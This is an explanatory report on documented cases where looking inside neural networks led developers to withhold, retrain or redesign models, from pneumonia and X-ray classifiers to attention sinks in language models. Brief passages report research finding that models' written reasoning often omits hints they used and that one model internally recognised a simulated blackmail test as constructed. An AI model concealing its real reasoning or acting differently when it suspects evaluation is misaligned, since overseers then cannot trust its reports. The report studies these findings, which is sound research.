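# When looking inside an AI model changed how it was trained or deployed

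## What counts as a documented case

Interpretability research examines the internal computations of neural networks. Its supporters and critics disagree about whether looking inside a model changes what engineers do, or whether testing the model's behaviour would have led them to the same decision. Developers of language models mostly work by giving a model prompts, scoring its outputs and adjusting the training. Looking inside is more expensive because it requires access to the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), specialised software and people who can interpret the results. The expense is easiest to justify with cases in which something researchers saw inside a model led a developer to change training data, a safeguard or a release plan. To judge such a case, a reader needs to know what can be seen inside a model and have a rule for deciding when a finding caused a decision.

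### Activations, layers and the stages of training

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each token into a long list of numbers. These lists then pass through a series of layers. In the transformer, the standard design for language models, attention layers move information between token positions, and feed-forward layers work on each position separately. Each layer adds its result to the list at each position, and the next layer works on the sum. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token.

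A model's activations are the lists of numbers it computes at each layer. GPT-2 XL, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 1,600 of these numbers per token at each layer, and their meaning isn't obvious to a person reading them. Activations depend on the prompt, while weights stay the same. Internal evidence comes from activations, weights or circuits (groups of components that carry out one computation together), and behavioural evidence comes from the model's outputs.

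Developers train a model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. In post-training, developers turn this text predictor into an assistant, using example conversations, tasks with automatic scoring, and preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt with the better one marked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes a growing share of recent capability gains to techniques that developers apply after the initial training. A bad batch of preference data needs a different fix from a flaw in the pretraining text, and the model's outputs may not show which one caused the problem.

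### Tools for reading and changing activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. To build one, researchers label some inputs, for example as true or false statements, record the activations that each input produces, and fit the probe to separate the two groups. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) describes probes as linear or logistic regressions that learn a direction for a concept. In the logistic case, the score is σ(w·h + b), where h is the activation, w is the learned direction, b is an offset and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1. A high score means that the activation resembles those from the true statements, but it doesn't establish that the model uses this information when it answers.

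Probes need labels, so researchers have to know in advance what they are looking for. With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), they don't. An SAE learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of only a few of them. Researchers then name each feature by reading the texts on which it is active. Features are a better unit of analysis than single neurons, because each neuron helps represent many concepts and each concept is spread over many neurons. *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* (2024) describes a well-known feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Russian and other languages, and on a photograph of the bridge. When researchers amplified the feature and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. This result matters more than the range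 of languages because it shows that the feature influences the model's outputs and isn't just active when the topic comes up.

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from activations in order to change what a model does. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, made one from two single-word prompts, "Love" and "Hate". They ran the model on each word, recorded the activations at a chosen layer l, and took the difference. During a later prompt they added that difference back in, scaled by a strength c:

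h′ = h + c · (h_love − h_hate)

Here h is the activation that the later prompt produces at layer l, and h′ replaces it before the remaining layers run. Without steering, the model continued "I hate you because" with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With steering, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so it is quick to apply and undo.

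An attribution graph maps which internal features influenced which others when a model produced one output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The model also used a shortcut alongside this two-step route. To check the graph, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features instead, which changed the model's answer to "Sacramento".

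That check was necessary because an attribution graph describes a simplified replacement for the model, so it can offer only hypotheses about the model itself. Lindsey and colleagues also report that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples come from those successes. A developer can't count on this method to explain why a model failed on a particular prompt.

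### Why written reasoning counts as behaviour

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. The model generates this text token by token like any other output, so it is not a view of the inside and can differ from the computation that produces the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example. When Claude added 36 and 59, one internal pathway approximated the sum while another worked out the last digit exactly. When asked how it had reached 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

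A model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions and checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged them. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models date from early 2025, and the rates for newer ones may well differ. Whatever the rates, this report doesn't count reading a model's written reasoning as looking inside it, because that doesn't require access to the model's activations. If the written reasoning already exposes a fault, the developer didn't need to look inside to find it.

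Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), a newer tool, also produce text, but their descriptions count as internal evidence because they derive from a model's activations. An NLA is a pair of models, one that turns an activation into a text description and one that rebuilds the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding. In a simulated blackmail scenario in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the descriptions referred to a "constructed scenario" in runs where the model's own writing expressed no suspicion of a test. This is a sign of evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is in a test. NLA descriptions can be wrong, and some include details that appear nowhere in the text the model had read. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by independent methods.

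### From an insight to an action

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) defines an action as a decision that people make in response to an interpretability insight and would not otherwise have made. The decision must also serve a purpose outside interpretability, such as better performance or improved safety, so building a second probe to study the first doesn't qualify. Many interpretability papers end with the suggestion that their findings could help make models safer, but a suggestion alone doesn't meet this definition.

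Orgad and colleagues grade how actionable research is on two scales, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely a work states the action, from a remark that the result "could inform safety research" to a specification exact enough for an engineer to implement. Validation is the strength of the evidence that the action helps, from an untested idea to a systematic evaluation. Work that proposes a specific way to optimise training but never tests it scores high on concreteness and low on validation. Work that scores low on both may still prove useful later. Orgad and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis by Geva and colleagues, which described feed-forward layers as a kind of memory that pairs keys with values. It recommended no particular action, but it helped to motivate methods for editing individual facts in a model, and some of those methods now score high on both scales.

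Orgad and colleagues think interpretability research rarely leads to actions of this kind. As evidence, they point to a citation study and state that most citations of interpretability papers do not credit them with any change to training, architecture or evaluation. In that study, *From Insights to Actions* (2024), Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues built a graph of 185,384 papers around two major language-processing conferences from 2018 to 2023 and surveyed 138 people in the field. They found that other researchers cite the most influential interpretability papers mainly as background, and next most often for their methods. Of the 50 most-cited papers from outside interpretability, 28 were not strongly influenced by any interpretability work.

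The summary is somewhat stronger than the data support. The graph labels citations as background, use of methods or comparison of results, which doesn't show whether anyone changed an architecture or a training run. Mosbach and colleagues also found that, among papers from outside the field that drew heavily on the most-cited interpretability work, over 33% proposed new methods, which is some evidence against the summary. That figure is hard to use here, though, because they count any analysis of a model's behaviour as interpretability, as well as analysis of its inner workings. For example, a method for reducing bias that builds on a set of test sentences about stereotypes counts as influenced by interpretability, although the evidence behind it is behavioural.

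Citations are a poor measure of what developers do, because a company that removes a faulty batch of training data after inspecting its model has no reason to cite anyone. The survey isn't adequate evidence either, since only one of its 138 respondents was an industry practitioner who was not a researcher. This report therefore examines individual cases.

### Four questions for every case

An account of a developer who looked inside a model and then changed something can be accurate in each part and still mislead about the connection. Four questions test it:

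1. What did researchers find inside the model, and by what method?
2. What did the developer decide to do?
3. Who attests that the finding led to the decision?
4. Would behavioural evidence have been enough?

The finding has to be specific enough that someone could check whether it is true. "A feature for flattery was active on the answers that raters preferred" meets this standard, but "the team studied the model's representations" only describes an activity. The decision has to be an identifiable change or judgement. If a developer says only that interpretability "informed" its work, readers can't tell what would have been different without it.

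Attestation is usually the weakest part of a case. Most methods for looking inside a model need its weights and activations, and Orgad and colleagues note that the most capable models are often proprietary and closed to outside analysis. Their developers are therefore usually the only source for what an inspection found and why they acted on it. For example, Anthropic reports that NLAs helped its researchers find the training data that made an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answer some English queries in other languages. Nobody outside the company can rerun that search. A developer's account is still evidence, and it is stronger when it includes dates, measurements and a description of what else the team tried. But a company that funds interpretability research has an interest in showing that the research is useful. When the weights are public, outsiders can repeat the experiment and confirm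 that a change works, but they can't confirm that an internal finding was the reason a developer made it.

The hardest question to answer is whether behavioural evidence alone would have been enough, because it asks about something that didn't happen. Noticing a fault is different from finding its cause. Users may complain about a strange habit long before anyone examines the model's internals, in which case behaviour was enough to reveal the problem. Internal evidence might still have helped engineers find the cause or choose between several repairs. Sceptics reply that a search through the training data, or a few more behavioural tests, would often have led to the same result with less effort.

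Hullman, in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, explains that properly measuring the value of information requires specifying the decision in full: the possible states of the world, the available actions, the information the decision-maker sees, and a rule for scoring each action in each state. In one of Hullman's examples, an auditor must decide whether to flag a model as having learned from toxic comments. The auditor sees prompts, outputs and a list of active SAE features, and scores a point for each correct call. The value of the information is the difference between the best possible score with it and the best possible score from the base rate alone.

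Hullman points out that an explanation is computed from the model and its inputs, so it adds no information for a perfectly rational decision-maker who already knows how those relate to the truth. Engineers, however, can run only some of the prompts that matter, and they often don't know which ones those are. Any advantage of internal evidence must then come from helping people with limited time to find what they would have missed or found too late. A controlled experiment can measure this by giving one team the internal tools and another team only the model's outputs. A developer repairing a product has little reason to run such a comparison, so for most changes to real products, people will have to judge how plausible it is that the internal evidence helped.

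### Three grades

Each case has one of three grades, depending on its outcome. A deployed change is one that a developer made to a product or released model because of evidence from inside a model. A research demonstration is a change that worked in an experiment but is not known to have shipped. An assessment input is evidence from inside a model that informed a judgement, such as whether the model is safe to release, without a recorded change.

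The grades describe what happened, however strong or weak the evidence is. The only evidence for a deployed change may be one sentence in a company's announcement, while a research demonstration may come with public code, a control group and a measured effect. The grades also differ from the scales of concreteness and validation, which rate a piece of research and don't record whether a developer acted on it. Orgad and colleagues place Anthropic's analysis of internal activations during a 2025 safety audit of Claude at the high end of both scales. The audit still counts as an assessment input unless the record shows that the analysis led Anthropic to change the model or its release.

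## Medical and image models withheld or retrained after inspection

In the mid-1990s, a project involving several institutions compared machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, but the project decided not to use them on patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why.

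### The asthma rule

The project measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On one dataset, the neural network reached 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds one weighted term for each patient characteristic. On a second dataset, the gap was only about 0.02.

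Another method in the comparison was less accurate than the neural networks but produced rules that people could read. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment reduced their risk below that of other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied patients with asthma that treatment.

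The researchers saw the asthma rule only in the rule-based model, but they inferred that the neural network must have learned it too, because it was more accurate and trained on the same records. They knew ways to repair the network, such as retraining it without asthma patients or deleting the asthma field. According to Caruana and colleagues, the project rejected the network because nobody could tell what else needed fixing. For example, if pregnant women also received more intensive care, the network might have learned to send them home. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but in a single weight that a researcher could set to zero or reverse.

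This case counts as an assessment input because the rule informed a judgement about whether a model was safe to use, and the project altered no existing product. Language-model developers now make similar judgements before a release. The account is first-hand, since Caruana writes in the abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* of the neural networks "we trained" on this data. But it appeared about twenty years after the decision, in a paper that promotes readable models.

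The same paper offers some support for the project's caution. Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model, which graphs the risk for each characteristic and for a few pairs of characteristics, on records of 14,199 patients from the second dataset. It reached an AUC of 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. It learned the asthma pattern and also linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to a lower risk of death. The original project had not noticed the last two patterns. Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier or more aggressive care explains both, but they had not confirmed this.

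A researcher could have found the asthma fault without looking inside the network, by giving it two copies of a patient's record that differed only in asthma and comparing the predicted risks. A table of death rates by asthma status would have exposed the pattern without any model. Both checks are easy to run, but someone has to think of asthma first or work through all 46 characteristics in the data. Ordinary accuracy tests would not have helped, because the patients in the test set had received the same care as those in the training set. In slides from a later talk, Caruana (2017) argues that even an AUC of 0.95 doesn't make a model safe for patients, and that a human expert must be able to understand and edit it first. The pneumonia case supports the first claim better than the second, because comparing outputs could have revealed the fault even in a model that nobody could understand.

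### How a heatmap shows what a classifier used

Image classifiers have no list of rules to read. Heatmap attribution instead estimates how much each pixel contributed to one decision. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used a method called layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards through the model:

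1. Run an image through the model and record the activations.
2. Take the model's score for one class, such as "horse", as the total relevance to share out.
3. Divide that total among the neurons in the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed.
4. Repeat for every layer down to the pixels, and colour each pixel by its share.

The rule for the third step is:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) · R_j

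Here R_j is the relevance of neuron j in the upper layer, z_ij is what neuron i in the lower layer contributed to it, and the sum over k covers all the lower-layer neurons that feed into j. If a neuron with relevance 6 received contributions of 2 and 1 from two neurons, it passes 4 to the first and 2 to the second. Total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the class score. Because the calculation needs the model's weights and activations, this kind of heatmap counts as internal evidence.

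### The horse classifier and the source tag

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied LRP to two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs covering 20 types of object. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patterns across an image and feeds the summary to a linear model. On horses, they had similar average precision, 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

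The neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a copyright tag naming their source. When the researchers edited the tag out of such a photograph, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. Removing the tag made almost no difference to the neural network's output. The faulty model in this well-known example was therefore the Fisher vector classifier, which is not a neural network, while the neural network relied on the animal.

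Reading heatmaps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also grouped them automatically by similarity. The grouping separated four ways the Fisher vector classifier recognised horses, two of which relied on the tag. It also revealed that the neural network identified some aeroplanes by the padding the researchers had added at the image borders to make the pictures square. An earlier manual inspection of heatmaps for all 20 classes had missed this.

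Lapuschkin and colleagues say that such groupings can help to improve a model or a dataset, but they do not report cleaning the benchmark or retraining the classifier. The horse case therefore shows inspection informing an assessment of a model. A tester could also have found the tag using only the model's outputs, by covering one patch of each photograph at a time and watching for a drop in the score. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude, from the tag going unnoticed for almost a decade, that analysing a model from observations alone "does not work". The delay shows that benchmark scores did not reveal the tag. The edits that confirmed the fault were also behavioural tests, and the heatmap showed the researchers where to make them.

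A later study, *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024), examined and repaired CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with text. Using a version of LRP that explains why a model treats two images as similar, the researchers found that CLIP matched two pictures of garbage trucks partly by a text logo in the corner. A truck classifier built on CLIP was 85.0% accurate on the original images and 80.5% accurate once the researchers had added the logo to every image. They then removed the parts of an early layer that responded most strongly to text, which raised accuracy to 85.0% on the images with logos and 85.2% on the originals.

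The same study examined a system for spotting manufacturing defects. The heatmaps suggested that it relied partly on very fine detail, which a developer could easily remove by accident. When the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the images, which smooths them, the share of defects the system missed rose from 4% to 26%. They then added a blurring step at the input, and the system's F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms, recovered from 0.80 to 0.93. Both repairs are research demonstrations, but the link from finding to change is unusually clear because the same team made both the finding and the change and published its code.

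### When heatmaps mislead

A heatmap can look sensible and still be unrelated to what the model learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tested for this by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, starting from the top layer and working down. A map that explains the trained network should change as its weights are replaced. Gradient maps and GradCAM maps did change. The gradient measures how much the model's score would shift if a pixel changed slightly. Maps from two other popular methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, stayed the same no matter how many layers the researchers randomized.

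A second check in the same work trained networks on images with random labels. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), a review of these results, reports that only two of the methods fully passed both checks. Many methods produced a sensible-looking map of a handwritten zero for a network that could do no better than guess. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which proposes a new image classifier, still applies the weight-scrambling check to its own maps.

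LRP, the method behind the horse case, has a similar weakness. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found that LRP maps of a bird still showed the bird's structure after the weights in several blocks of layers were randomized. The horse heatmaps alone would be weak evidence, but the finding is convincing because removing and adding the tag changed the classifier's answer.

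Results also depend on how researchers run the check. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) scrambled the weights of chest X-ray models and counted a method as passing if its map changed at least as much as it would for a completely different X-ray. GradCAM and both guided methods passed. A developer therefore has to test a heatmap method on the model in question rather than pick one from a general list of reliable methods.

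### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

Sceptics of looking inside a medical image model would instead test it on images from a hospital that supplied none of its training data. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from those two sources but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

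Zech and colleagues found a likely cause almost entirely from the model's behaviour and the data. In the Mount Sinai images 34.2% of cases had pneumonia, against 1.2% in the NIH images, so a model could score well just by recognising the source. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The researchers then built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two sources. With equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 on images from the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When nearly all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, it rose to 0.899 on images from the training hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The experiment suggests balancing the training data as a remedy, and it did not require looking inside a model.

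Zech and colleagues made heatmaps for a separate network that they had trained to identify the hospital. The heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. The token was a real clue, but cropping it out would have left many others. When the researchers examined 100 NIH images region by region, an average of about 36 of the 49 regions in an image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

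The same problem appeared in an extreme form during the COVID-19 pandemic, because developers often took all of their positive X-rays from one source and all of their negative ones from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) trained networks on data assembled this way, as published papers had. They tested the networks on unseen images from the same sources and on a second dataset that stood in for new hospitals. Accuracy stayed high on the first set but fell by half on the second, according to an announcement by their department, the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), which doesn't specify the measure. Networks trained on the second dataset, whose images all came from one region, also did worse on outside data.

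Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* adds that the team audited hundreds of models to allow for chance differences between training runs. After seeing performance drop, they used heatmaps and image-generating networks to look for specific shortcuts. The models relied on text markers, the patient's position and the corners of the image, as well as or instead of the lungs.

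No product is known to have changed as a result, so this case is also classed as an input to assessment. The Allen School reports that at least one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but it was unclear whether doctors used it for patient care or only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use of such models was "rare or nonexistent", partly because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

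The drop in performance on outside data was reason enough not to use these models. Knowing which shortcuts they relied on could help a developer build a better one, but heatmaps give only part of that information. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) found that an X-ray's contrast and sharpness, which depend on the equipment and its settings, can also act as shortcuts. A heatmap shows locations, so it is poorly suited to revealing a property of the whole image.

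Looking inside a model is more useful when outside data is missing or has the same flaw as the model. Kauffmann and colleagues simulated the shortage of data early in the pandemic by building a COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images. Its overall accuracy was 88.6%, but on images from one of its two sources, it wrongly flagged 40% of the healthy cases as COVID-19. The researchers could find this by calculating accuracy separately for each source only because they knew where each image came from. Using heatmaps, which don't require that information, they traced the fault to text annotations on the X-rays. They did not report a repair for this classifier.

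Some faults would go undetected no matter how many hospitals a model was tested at. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. Many X-rays labelled as showing the condition also show the tube, and a model might learn to detect the tube instead. It could then do well at every hospital that treats collapsed lungs this way, but miss patients in an emergency department who have not yet received a tube. The asthma rule was a fault of the same kind, caused by medical practice rather than by one hospital's equipment. To find either fault by testing the model's behaviour, a tester would have to suspect it and collect cases that would reveal it.

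### Newer tools in medical models

Researchers have started to apply sparse autoencoders to medical models. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) found that ten features recovered 87.8% of a medical image model's performance on later tasks, and that the features tended to match concepts people can describe in words. *PSF-Med* (2026) applied the technique to MedGemma 4B, a model that answers questions about medical images, to study why its answers sometimes flip when a question is reworded. Both papers study what the models represent, and neither describes a hospital or company changing or withholding a product.

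Another approach is to inspect the training data. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes a 2026 tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration that checks medical datasets for hidden biases. In the horse and X-ray cases, the tags and markers were visible in the images before anyone trained a model on them.

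## Model architectures changed after inspection of their internals

Inspection can also reveal a fault in a network's architecture, meaning the number, size and arrangement of its layers. Developers often choose an architecture by training several versions and keeping the one that scores best. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) instead looked at what the leading image classifier of the time had learned and redesigned its first layers to fix the defects they saw.

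### Filters in an image classifier

The classifier was a convolutional network that Krizhevsky and colleagues had built in 2012. A network of this type slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image and records how strongly each region matches. The stride is the number of pixels that a filter moves at each step. First-layer filters act directly on pixels, so researchers can display them as small pictures. For deeper layers, Zeiler and Fergus ran the computation backwards:

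1. Choose one activation and set all the others in its layer to zero.
2. Undo pooling, the step that keeps only the largest value in each small region, by returning each value to the position it came from.
3. Set any negative values to zero.
4. Apply the layer's filters in reverse, and repeat for each lower layer down to the pixels.

Zeiler and Fergus produced pictures of the patterns that caused activations in an image model. In the first layer, they found filters for very fine and very coarse detail but few for anything in between. In the second layer, they saw aliasing, false patterns that appear when a system samples an image too coarsely, which they attributed to the first layer's large stride. They reduced the first-layer filters from 11×11 pixels to 7×7 and the stride from 4 to 2.

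On the validation images, Zeiler and Fergus's new design had a top-5 error of 16.5%, compared with 18.1% for their copy of the original network. Top-5 error is the share of images for which the right label is not among a model's five best guesses. The error for the single best guess fell from 40.5% to 38.4%. Pictures of the filters during training also showed that a few first-layer filters had grown to dominate the rest, so Zeiler and Fergus capped the size of every filter. They call this step crucial but don't report its separate effect.

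Zeiler and Fergus made the changes themselves and cite the defects as their reason, so the case is a well-documented research demonstration. The pictures may not have been necessary, though, because filter size and stride have only a few sensible values and a developer could try them all. Zeiler and Fergus further reduced the error from 16.5% to 16.0% just by widening three middle layers, which required no pictures. But one training run took about 12 days on a single graphics card, so a diagnosis that ruled out even a few runs would have saved weeks.

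They did not test the smaller filters and the shorter stride separately, so the improvement doesn't confirm both diagnoses. A later review, *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), calls the subjective reading of such pictures a major limitation of the approach. In this case, the error rate was an independent check on the redesign as a whole.

### Attention and the softmax

The remaining cases come mostly from transformers. Each of a transformer's attention layers contains many heads that work in parallel. For every token, a head computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the key of each token it can see, which gives a score x for each one. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights:

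w_i = e^(x_i) / Σ_j e^(x_j)

An attention head outputs the sum of the tokens' values, each multiplied by its weight. The weights always add up to 1, so the head has to give some tokens weight even when none of them is relevant to its task.

Suppose a head sees three irrelevant tokens and scores each −2. Since e^(−2) is about 0.135, the softmax gives each token a weight of 0.135/0.406, or 0.333, and the head passes on a blend of three irrelevant values. Adding 1 to the denominator lowers each weight to 0.135/1.406, or 0.096, and the remaining 0.711 goes to no token. The extra 1 has little effect when a token is relevant. If one token scores 4 and the other two score −2, the relevant token's weight is 0.995 without the extra 1 and 0.977 with it.

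A model with the ordinary softmax can get a similar result by giving one unimportant token a high score and a value that contributes little. The table shows what happens when the model uses the first token this way, with a score of 2, and when an engineer then deletes that token.

| Situation | First token | Second token | Third token | No token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All score −2, ordinary softmax | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 |
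| All score −2, extra 1 in the denominator | 0.096 | 0.096 | 0.096 | 0.711 |
| First token scores 2, ordinary softmax | 0.965 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0 |
| The same, after deleting the first token | deleted | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the last row, two tokens that the head had almost ignored have 28 times their previous weight.

### Attention sinks and long conversations

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* that language models do use their first tokens in this way. They wanted models to handle conversations longer than their training texts. A model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache, which grows with the conversation. Keeping only the most recent tokens saves memory, but the models failed as soon as the first few tokens left the cache.

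They measured the failure by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. On a long book, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when its cache held the latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it held the first four tokens and the latest 1,020.

When the researchers plotted the attention weights of a smaller Llama-2 model, they saw that nearly all heads above the bottom two layers put heavy weight on the first token, whatever the text was about. They named such tokens attention sinks. To check whether the words themselves mattered, they replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, and perplexity was still only 5.60. Position therefore mattered far more than content. Every later token can attend to the first one, so training can easily make it a sink.

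The StreamingLLM method always keeps the first four tokens in the cache and otherwise keeps only recent ones. It ran stably on texts of 4 million tokens and was up to 22.2 times faster than recomputing the recent window for each new token. It doesn't extend a model's memory, because the model still can't use anything that has left the cache. According to MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, a first-person account of the work, Intel added the method to its software for running models in October 2023, followed by Hugging Face in December and NVIDIA in January 2024.

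This counts as a deployed change, since companies altered products that run released models. But behavioural evidence revealed the problem and could have led to the solution, because perplexity jumped when the first tokens disappeared and an engineer who noticed the timing could have put them back. The attention plots showed why such uninformative tokens mattered. They also suggested a change to the models themselves, which the timing alone would not have done.

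Xiao and colleagues tested that change by training three small models of 160 million parameters each. The first used the ordinary softmax. The second added 1 to the softmax denominator, which Evan Miller had proposed earlier in 2023 as "softmax-off-by-one". The third had a special learned token at the start of every training text to serve as a sink. With that token as the only initial token in its cache, the third model reached a perplexity of 18.01. The ordinary model reached 18.49 with one initial token and 18.05 with two. The model with the extra 1 still depended on real early tokens, with a perplexity of 29,214 when none were in the cache and 19.90 when one was.

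### The learned sink term in gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released two language models with public weights, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a learned bias in the softmax denominator of each attention head. If b is the number that a head learns, the weights become:

w_i = e^(x_i) / (e^b + Σ_j e^(x_j))

Setting b to 0 gives Miller's version. A larger b makes it easier for the head to ignore every token, and training can set a different b for each head.

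The model card describes the term as "similar to off-by-one attention and attention sinks", cites both pieces of work, and says the term lets a head attend to no tokens. MIT HAN Lab states that the card "explicitly attributes" the design to StreamingLLM, but the card only notes a resemblance and doesn't explain how OpenAI chose the design. Still, the term's stated purpose matches the need that the attention plots had exposed, so the case is best classed as a deployed change with thin documentation.

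OpenAI may have had another reason for adding the term. Attention layers in gpt-oss alternate between attending to the whole text and attending to a window of only 128 tokens. Beyond the first 128 tokens, heads in the windowed layers can't attend to the first token, so they can't use it as a sink. A built-in term avoids this problem, although the model card doesn't mention this reason.

The effect of the term on gpt-oss is unknown, because the card's description of the architecture doesn't compare the model with one trained without it. The experiment by Xiao and colleagues doesn't settle the question, because it didn't test the same kind of term. Their best result came from a learned token, which can attract more weight from some queries than from others. OpenAI's term is also learned, but it is the same for every query. The off-by-one version, which did worse, also used the same term for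 every query, but that term wasn't learned.

MIT HAN Lab speculates that the term also helped OpenAI store most of the models' weights in about 4 bits each. Its reasoning is that sinks come with extremely large activations, which are hard to represent in few bits. This evidence is indirect, because the model card describes compressing weights, not activations.

### Gated attention in Qwen's research

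Alibaba's Qwen team reached a different solution by a different route. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, trained more than 30 variants of two language models, adding a gate at various points in the attention layer. The best variant applies the gate to each head's output:

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

Here Y is the head's output, X is the activation at the current token, W is a matrix of learned weights, σ maps each of its inputs to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The softmax weights still add up to 1, but a gate close to 0 removes most of the head's contribution.

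In a model with 15 billion parameters, the gate reduced average perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761 and raised the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 58.8 to 60.8. The added parameters don't fully explain the improvement, because an alternative that added about twice as many lowered perplexity only to 5.964, while a smaller gate with 1.6 million parameters lowered it to 5.792. The gate also made training more stable. In one setting with a high learning rate, the gated model trained normally while the ordinary model failed to train.

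Qiu and colleagues analysed the attention weights only afterwards. The first token received 46.7% of attention on average in the ordinary model and 4.8% in the gated one. The largest activation in each layer also fell, from an average of 1,053 to 94, which may explain the gated model's greater stability.

Qiu and colleagues' results suggest that removing the sink was not the main reason for the better scores. When all heads shared one set of gate values, the first token still received 30.1% of attention, yet perplexity was 5.801, nearly as low as with the best gate. They attribute part of the gain to placing a gate between two linear steps that the values pass through. Without the gate, the two steps are equivalent to a single, limited linear step, so adding it lets the layer compute more complicated functions.

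The sink may matter more for long texts. After training on texts of 32,000 tokens, the ungated model scored 79.5 on a long-text benchmark at that length, and the gated model scored 79.8. The researchers then adjusted both models to accept 128,000 tokens. At this longer length, the ungated model scored 31.7 and the gated model 58.8. The researchers suspect that the ungated model's sinks don't adapt well to the change, but they have no theory to explain it.

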